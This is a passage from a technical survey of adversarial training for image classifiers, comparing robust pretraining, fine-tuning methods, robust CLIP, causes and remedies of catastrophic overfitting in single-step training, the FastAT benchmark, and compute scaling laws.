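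Deployed networks are far from this setting, because real tasks don't differ only by a rotation and real data are not Gaussian. The theorem also describes the best weights that training could find, and Kumano's proof that training finds them covers only a restricted two-layer case. Adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. And where ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed distance of its best possible error, robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

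Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell by ten points. The Tiny-ImageNet result is weak because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced two-class task.

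### Fine-tuning ordinary and robust models

Most public pretrained models are non-robust, and adversarial fine-tuning can leave them with poor accuracy. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several on small datasets for 50 epochs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, one model's accuracy on clean validation images stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on photographs of cars and past epoch 30 on aircraft. The attacks seem to distort the pretrained features before the model has learned to use them for the new task, and little training is left by the time it starts learning.

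Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually. In epoch $t$, the attack uses

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\; \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{t-12}{25}\Big)\Big),$$

so the first 12 epochs have no attack and the full budget applies from epoch 37. The gradual rise is essential. When they switched from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12, clean accuracy on the cars fell to 1.9%. By the unit count, skipping the attack in the first 12 epochs would also save about a fifth of the computation.

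They trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from both ordinary and robust starting points, and tested it with a ten-step attack at 4/255:

| Starting model | Budget | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6% | 4.5% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary | Gradual | 78.4% | 38.0% | 88.9% | 57.7% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% | 62.0% | 86.1% | 68.4% |
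| Robust | Gradual | 80.2% | 49.7% | 88.4% | 63.9% |

The gradual budget keeps the ordinary model from failing, but robust pretraining still adds 24 points of robust accuracy on aircraft at the same clean accuracy. The gradual budget doesn't always improve robustness. Across six ordinary models and five datasets, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 2 of 30 at 8/255.

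A larger benchmark is less favourable to robust pretraining. Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, compared 40 pretrained models on six small datasets, each with two adversarial losses. When they trained only the last layer, or the whole network for five epochs, robust pretrained models took the top three places. When they trained the whole network for 50 epochs, the best robust pretrained model came ninth, and a ConvNeXt without robust pretraining came first, using the TRADES loss. The best 50-epoch model was also much more accurate, averaging about 66% across all datasets and tests, compared with about 41% for the best five-epoch model and 43% for the best model with only its last layer trained.

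The two studies may disagree because the benchmark's ranking combines performance on clean images, natural corruptions and three kinds of attack, while the table above shows robustness only to the kind of attack used in training. The clean-image term in TRADES may also help an ordinary model learn the new task early on. Both studies support starting from a robust model when a team can do only a short training run.

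### What training fewer weights saves

Fine-tuning a large model also takes a lot of memory, because the program stores a gradient and usually at least one running average for every weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this memory use by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and learning a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a correction of rank 32, LoRA trains 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* instead updates about 5% of the original weights in selected layers, choosing those with the largest gradients during one preliminary epoch of adversarial training.

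The results on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 1.12 s |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 1.63 s |
| Sparse | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 1.11 s |

Neither LoRA nor sparse updating removes any attack steps, so neither saves time. LoRA is 46% slower, probably because its extra matrices are used in every pass. LoRA saves only 6% of memory here and sparse updating only 15%, because intermediate results take up most of the memory. These savings should grow with the size of the model.

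LoRA also loses robustness on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.9%, compared with 14.3% for sparse updates and 14.9% for training all the weights. Sparse updates therefore help a team whose model barely fits on its GPU, but saving time requires fewer attack steps or fewer epochs.

### Robust image-text models

With an image-text model, users may not need to train anything. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and one for text, pretrained to place each image near its caption. To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the description closest to the image. If someone makes the image encoder robust, every classifier built on it in this way should inherit some of the robustness, and the adaptation cost $a$ is practically zero.

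Earlier projects fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet images with their class labels. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, instead kept CLIP's original task of matching images to captions. They collected a million captioned images from the web and used PGD-2, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, to alter the images in each batch so that they matched their captions less well. They then trained the image encoder to match the altered images to their captions again, with penalties for moving too far from the original model's outputs. They did all of this on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

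They tested the result on 14 datasets without further training, averaging over three attacks:

| Model | Clean | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet labels | 51.4% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned on captions, full method | 55.8% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 5.9% |

Training on captions gave better results than training on labels, on both clean and attacked images. But the model has almost no robustness at 4/255, and even at 1/255 its robust accuracy ranged from 79% on a ten-class set of everyday objects to 4% on a country-recognition task. The small training budget probably explains this more than any limit of image-text models, since AdvXL's web-scale adversarial training reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, although with a much larger network. Xing and colleagues also found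 that clean and robust accuracy were still rising as they added captioned images.

### Borrowing robustness from an ordinary model

Another way to train a robust model is to have it copy a robust teacher, but somebody must first train the teacher. Adversarial examples made for one version of CLIP often fail to fool a version with a different architecture, so Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, use an ordinary CLIP model as the teacher. They attack the target model, show the attacked images to the teacher, and train the target to match the teacher's answers.

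This method avoids training a robust teacher, but it still runs PGD-2 attacks during training. An epoch took 1,486 seconds, compared with 406 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1,112 for standard adversarial fine-tuning. When the target copied the teacher on clean images only, robust accuracy was just 11.7%.

The full method reached 35.2% average robust accuracy under PGD-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but 11.4% under two stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The first figure is probably inflated. The original CLIP scored 17.4% in this PGD-10 test, while Xing and colleagues measured 3.1% for the same architecture at the same budget on a similar set of tasks. Their own model lost less than two points when they replaced PGD-10 with AutoAttack.

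The method works because different architectures have partly different weaknesses, and sharing one model removes that variety. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes how an attacker can download a public encoder and prepare adversarial examples that work against the models people have built on it, even after fine-tuning. Robust training may increase the danger to other models. In the experiments of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better than examples made on ordinary ones, and they transferred best to other adversarially trained models. The robust accuracies in this section already assume that the attacker has the model's weights, so publishing a model does not lower them, but users do lose the extra protection of keeping their weights secret.

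## Whether single-step training stays robust

Sharing a robust model saves its users computation, but someone still has to train it. Single-step training greatly reduces the computation this takes, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness. Wong and colleagues encountered this when they started FGSM from the clean image or used too large a step. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, each with its own remedy.

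### How the collapse unfolds

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Just before the collapse, the network was 43.5% accurate under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell to zero within one epoch while accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought that the network had become twice as robust.

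Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the weights as often as every 25 batches, where an epoch has about 380. At that resolution, the collapse has several stages:

1. At first, FGSM and PGD change an image in similar directions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.8.
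2. Over 200 to 300 batches, the similarity falls to about 0.3. Robust accuracy has not yet dropped.
3. Accuracy under PGD-10 collapses over about 75 batches. The first images to fail tend to be those that the network classified correctly by the smallest margins.
4. FGSM no longer finds damaging changes, so the network is effectively training on clean images. Its clean accuracy rises, and the training loss gives no sign of trouble.

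Very short PGD attacks can also fail to detect the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Wong and colleagues caught the collapse by running a five-step attack on a single batch at the end of each epoch, and Pan's result suggests that a team shouldn't use a weaker check. A stronger check is practical, since running PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after every epoch adds about 9%, by the unit count, to the computation of single-step training on CIFAR-10.

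A team that detects the collapse can go back to the last good checkpoint, but that network is only partly trained. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy when they stopped random-start FGSM training early, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a random point near it:

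$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

This measure, called gradient alignment, equals 1 if the loss is a linear function of the pixels. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the problem could not be traced to particular filters.

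Wong and colleagues had a competing explanation. They thought that FGSM needs a random start because the network must train on changes of every size within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by modifying PGD-10 so that it always moved every pixel the full distance. Without training on any intermediate changes, the network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10.

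They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter, and a straight line is a better approximation over a short distance. With a step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2\varepsilon^2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon^3}}.$$

For the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the perturbation length is about $0.89\varepsilon$, or 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well without a random start. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy with that step and 36.4% with the full step of 8/255, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

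The random start only raises the perturbation budget at which single-step training fails. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy at 10/255 was zero. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, at somewhat higher budgets.

To prevent the collapse, GradAlign adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as gradient alignment falls. This worked on CIFAR-10 at budgets of up to 32/255. But the penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate through a gradient calculation. This makes it about three times as slow as FGSM training and removes much of its speed advantage over PGD.

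### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that takes almost no extra time. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from twice the budget and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon).$$

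The program does not clip the result back to the budget, because clipping weakens the attack when the noise is large. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 6 brightness steps and FGSM raises it by another 8. With a budget of 8, clipping leaves a total change of 8, of which the attack contributed only 2. De Jorge and colleagues measured this effect and found that clipped examples became more like images with only noise added. They treat the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping, so the attack does not need to stay within the budget around the original image.

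Without clipping, a pixel can change by up to $3\varepsilon$. If the noise and the attack are roughly independent, the root-mean-square change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{4/3+1}$, or about $1.5\varepsilon$, which is much longer than a plain FGSM change. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse, so the length of the change cannot fully explain why training collapses. Local linearity may still explain it, because N-FGSM left the loss about as smooth as GradAlign did. Strong noise apparently has the same effect as GradAlign's penalty, at a third of the computation. Across three datasets of small images and a wide range of budgets, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness.

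### Shortcuts that resemble backdoors

Loss of linearity describes how the attack fails, but it doesn't explain how a network can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the object. In FGSM training, the pattern would reveal the correct label, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found.

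To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and added a penalty that pushed new changes away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended with no robustness, while adding the penalty preserved 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is fairly direct evidence that class-specific patterns contribute to the collapse. However, the paper also found that after the collapse, the FGSM changes for different classes overlapped almost completely, which should make the label harder to infer from them. Zhao and colleagues reply that the revealing pattern may be only a small part of the change.

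They also borrowed two remedies from research on backdoors. One is to train a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch and then resume adversarial training. This restored robustness, but the collapse tended to recur. The other is a penalty on unusually large weights. If $\bar w$ is the average size of the weights in a layer, each weight $w$ adds

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w} - 10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|$$

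to the loss. The exponential factor is less than 0.01 for a weight five averages away from $\bar w$ and about 7 for one twelve averages away, so the penalty affects almost nothing except outliers. Training with it stayed stable in all three runs and kept 15.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs of the same comparison, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at this budget, so the two groups probably used different settings.

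### Choosing the step size from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested it against FGSM steps of many other sizes. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network had learned to classify correctly near the attack distance used in training but made errors between the original image and that distance. Training at a fixed distance is not enough to cause the problem, though, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD also moved every pixel by a fixed amount and worked well.

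Their method, SORA, chooses the step size by estimating how the loss curves. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the attack, $p$ its sign and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Along the direction $p$, the loss is approximately

$$L + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^\top H p,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$. If the curve bends downward, it peaks at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1 / p^\top H p$, and a longer step would overshoot. Computing $H$ is far too expensive. But, as in free training, the backward pass for the weight update can also supply a gradient for the pixels, here $g'$ on the attacked image. The difference between $g'$ and $g$ shows how strongly the loss curves, which leads to the rule

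$$\alpha^* = \min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big), \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the loss is nearly linear, $v$ is close to 1 and the step reaches its maximum of $2\varepsilon$. At $v = 0.5$ the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. The program averages $v$ over recent batches, uses the average for the next batch, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$. This adds almost no computation.

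Comparing $g$ with $g'$ also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, their similarity began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost all the time, so adapting it made little difference. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images with fine textures:

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
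|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

AAER penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the clean image. Teymourian and colleagues used the best published settings for the rival methods and one fixed setting for their own method, SORA. They also searched for better settings for the rivals, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. A team with unusual images therefore has good reason not to rely on results from CIFAR-10. However, the comparison is not independent, and the benchmark described below does not include SORA.

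### Weight drift

Pan's study asks where the weights go during the collapse, and whether training could bring them back. It relies on weight averaging. Besides the weights $w$ that it is training, the program keeps a running average $\bar w$, which it updates after every batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w.$$

The average mainly reflects the last 2,000 batches or so, which is about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Pan saved both sets of weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training and compared the two checkpoints on either side of the collapse:

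| | Trained weights, before | Trained weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Similarity of the training attack to PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Next, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their trained ones, $\bar w + t(w - \bar w)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly in the last part of the path. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that barely affects the training loss, where the gradient cannot correct them, rather than settling in a better solution.

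This complements the linearity account more than it replaces it. Pan measured the training loss with a single-step attack, which fails to find damaging changes once the loss is no longer linear, so the loss was bound to look flat. The new finding is that the averaged weights stay robust for a while after the trained weights have collapsed. Pan also restored the layers that had changed most to their earlier state. This raised accuracy under PGD only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse, so the damage seems to be spread through the network. That fits poorly with the idea that a few outlying weights cause the collapse, although Zhao and colleagues studied individual weights, not whole layers.

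The proposed remedy is to reset the trained weights to the average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. The reset has to come quickly. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%.

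Pan tested the reset on a new single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Several recent methods include such a penalty. For example, You and Lee (2025) derive one in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* by replacing the loss on attacked images with an upper bound. This bound consists of the clean loss, a term for the direction in which the attack moves the output, and a quarter of the squared distance the output moves.

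Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10 without resets and in none with them, averaging 50.5% under AutoAttack with resets. Each run took about 1.05 hours, against about two hours for PGD training. The method did slightly better than PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-100 (27.2% against 26.9%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.5% against 19.8%). No resets occurred in the main experiments on those two datasets, so the gains come from the training loss. Pan tuned that loss separately for each dataset by comparing AutoAttack scores in small sweeps, which may account for some of these narrow leads.

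The reset could not rescue plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan observed the drift, because the average eventually deteriorates there too. It also depends on the validation images. In one collapsed run, validation accuracy stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared. Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence of reliability because, as Pan points out, they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

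### The FastAT Benchmark

The developers of these methods used different networks, schedules and attacks, so their own figures are hard to compare. In April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase, the FastAT Benchmark. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet, always with a budget of 8/255, no extra data and three random seeds. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

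| Method | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 82.4% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 80.7% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 80.5% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 79.4% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 78.6% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 77.7% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |

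LIET removes label information during training, which fits the idea that the collapse depends on leaked labels. FGSM-RS-CS starts from random noise and adds a penalty that discourages sudden changes in the loss. LIET came within half a point of PGD and took 37% as long, while FGSM-RS-CS came within two points and took 26% as long. These results are good evidence that single-step training can produce robust networks, since AutoAttack is a much harder test than the attack used in training. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would make its result more convincing. They have released their code.

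On Tiny-ImageNet, with 64-by-64 images in 200 classes, the order changes:

| Method | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 19.9% | 44.8% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 19.8% | 48.1% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 18.8% | 47.5% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 18.7% | 43.6% | 10,000 s | 6.64 GB |
| GradAlign | 17.9% | 45.4% | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |

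The difference in robustness between LIET and PGD is within the variation between runs, but PGD's clean accuracy is three points higher. N-FGSM is a better choice than FGSM-RS-CS here, since it is faster, needs less memory and is more accurate on clean images. GradAlign took longer than PGD and was less robust, so it no longer has a practical use at this budget.

### Which methods used weight averaging

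Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but their results list PGD both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the entry without averaging has 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.2 points lower than the other, though the two should match if every method used averaging.

Every method except the plain PGD baseline most likely used weight averaging. On both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, PGD with averaging, FGSM and N-FGSM all needed the same amount of memory, while plain PGD needed 0.09 gigabytes less. An extra set of weights would account for about half of that gap. Pan's later paper also refers to the averaged weights that the benchmark keeps for its single-step methods.

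The distinction matters because Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. N-FGSM beats plain PGD by more than three points, but much of that lead probably comes from averaging. When PGD also uses averaging, no single-step method in the benchmark beats it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET leads it by only a tenth of a point on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points and added only 73 seconds to a run of nearly two hours, though it lowered clean accuracy by three points.

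### Misleading scores, unstable runs and memory

Some methods combine high clean accuracy with poor robustness. SSAT, a single-step method that varies the step size, had the best clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, at 59.8%, but only 11.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 51.5% under PGD-50 and 38.3% under AutoAttack. This gap was 13 points, compared with under four for PGD-trained networks, which suggests that SSAT's gradients are unreliable for PGD. High clean accuracy can also come with reasonable robustness. GAT, which adds a penalty to guide the attack, had 85.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a respectable 49.2% under AutoAttack, but its AutoAttack accuracy was only 11.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

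PGD tests favour even good single-step methods. LIET beat PGD training by nearly two points under PGD-50 but lost by half a point under AutoAttack. Many earlier comparisons between fast methods used only PGD, so small leads in them may not mean much.

The average over three seeds can also hide a collapse in one run. ELLE, a method related to GradAlign that needs less compute, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those numbers. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with less than 0.2 for LIET and for PGD with averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a version of AAER averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, a result that appears in Pan's paper but not in the benchmark's own table. A team that can do only one run should probably give more weight to stability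 than to half a point of average accuracy.

Pan and Yao's procedure also makes the methods look more stable than they are. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, so a run that collapsed late could still produce a robust network. This is presumably why plain FGSM scored 37.3% in the benchmark, while Wong and colleagues measured zero at the end of training, as did Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

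Memory becomes a problem for methods that store a change for every training image and use it as the starting point in the next epoch. One such method, FGSM-PGI, nearly matched LIET's robustness on all three datasets. It needed 2.5 gigabytes on CIFAR-10 but 18.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, where N-FGSM needed 4.6. Storage grows with the number and size of the images, so storing one change per image for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels would take about 770 gigabytes in standard precision, far more than any one GPU holds.

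### Larger images, larger networks and other budgets

The benchmark's largest images are 64 pixels wide. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while the strongest robust ImageNet models have hundreds of millions or more. The few experiments on larger images don't follow the pattern from CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, which is the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds.

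The perturbation budget matters as much as image size. On CIFAR-10, nearly all methods perform equally well up to 6/255, and FGSM with a random start begins to fail between 8/255 and 10/255, depending on the study. The benchmark's single budget of 8/255 is therefore close to the point of failure, where small differences in training can determine whether a run collapses. At 16/255, the most robust network that Zhao and colleagues trained was only 22.5% accurate under AutoAttack.

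Pan and Yao also excluded extra and generated images to compare only the training methods. The most robust CIFAR-10 models, however, train on far more generated images than the 50,000 originals, and the benchmark does not show whether single-step training would remain stable over the longer runs this involves.

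## Whether more compute would close the gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the main public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 gets 75.3% of attacked images right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. Two groups have each trained more than 200 networks to estimate how much of this gap more computation could close. Both conclude that more computation alone won't close it, but they disagree on how much it would still improve robustness.

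### Small returns in 320 training runs

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. All were WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks common in this research, with 36 to 266 million weights. The runs differed in the number of attack steps (1 to 10), the loss (ordinary PGD or TRADES), the activation function and the length of training. Some added a million synthetic images. The researchers divided the runs into 19 ranges by computation, took the best AutoAttack score in each range and fitted a curve:

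$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%. Electricity costs and carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase multiplies them by about nine, as expected if each operation takes roughly the same energy. The longest runs took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each GPU draws 300 watts, such a run would use about 730 kilowatt-hours, costing about $87 and emitting about 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide, based on the study's figures for cooling, electricity prices and US carbon intensity.

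Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. However, they take the growth rates for ordinary training from earlier research, and the exponent relating accuracy to computation is weak evidence. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve is nearly flat for any good classifier. If an ordinary network went from 95% to 99% accuracy with 100 times the computation, the exponent would be about 0.009, even though the network had eliminated four-fifths of its errors.

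The curve also depends on how well the group trained its networks. Their best network reached 60.1% when the record was already 71%. When they repeated an earlier recipe with a published score of 63.6%, they got 59.9%, even though they had checked their code and settings carefully. That 3.7-point shortfall is more than twice the gain their curve predicts from ten times as much computation.

### Synthetic images as training data

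Debenedetti and colleagues also used the 320 runs to build a model that predicts a network's robustness from its training settings. The most informative settings were synthetic images, the loss and the number of weights, which were more useful than computation. Larger networks helped more when synthetic images were available.

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which learns from the original 50,000 photographs and can then produce as many new labelled images as a team wants. They help because adversarially trained networks easily overfit small datasets, in line with the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while training a mid-sized transformer for a fixed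 1,000 epochs:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Replacing 90% of the photographs with generated images raised robust accuracy by 17 points with no extra training steps. Generating the images takes computation, but Debenedetti and colleagues consider it negligible compared with adversarial training, and many training runs can share the same images.

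### A formula for model size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues included image quality in their scaling law. They measured it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero means no measurable difference. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

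$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that a larger network or dataset can't lower. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under PGD-40:

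$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

Adversarial training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations, compared with $6ND$ for ordinary training of a language model. It takes more because these networks use each weight at an average of about 145 positions in the image, and because each training step includes ten attack steps.

For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the lowest loss when model size and dataset size grow at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used too few images and networks that were too large. The previous best model had 267 million weights and scored 70.7% under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that scored 71.6%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation for each prediction.

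Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. By the $7822\,ND$ rule, this took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 34 times as many as the longest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues, whose curve predicts only about 62% under AutoAttack for that much computation. The exponent of 0.01 therefore describes their recipes, which used at most a million synthetic images, and not what computation can achieve in general.

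Returns still diminish under the newer formula. Each tenfold increase in computation, divided well between a larger network and more data, removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. For the best network, the next tenfold increase would raise accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues provide a rough check, since the formula rests entirely on WideResNets and they trained transformers:

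| Transformer | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
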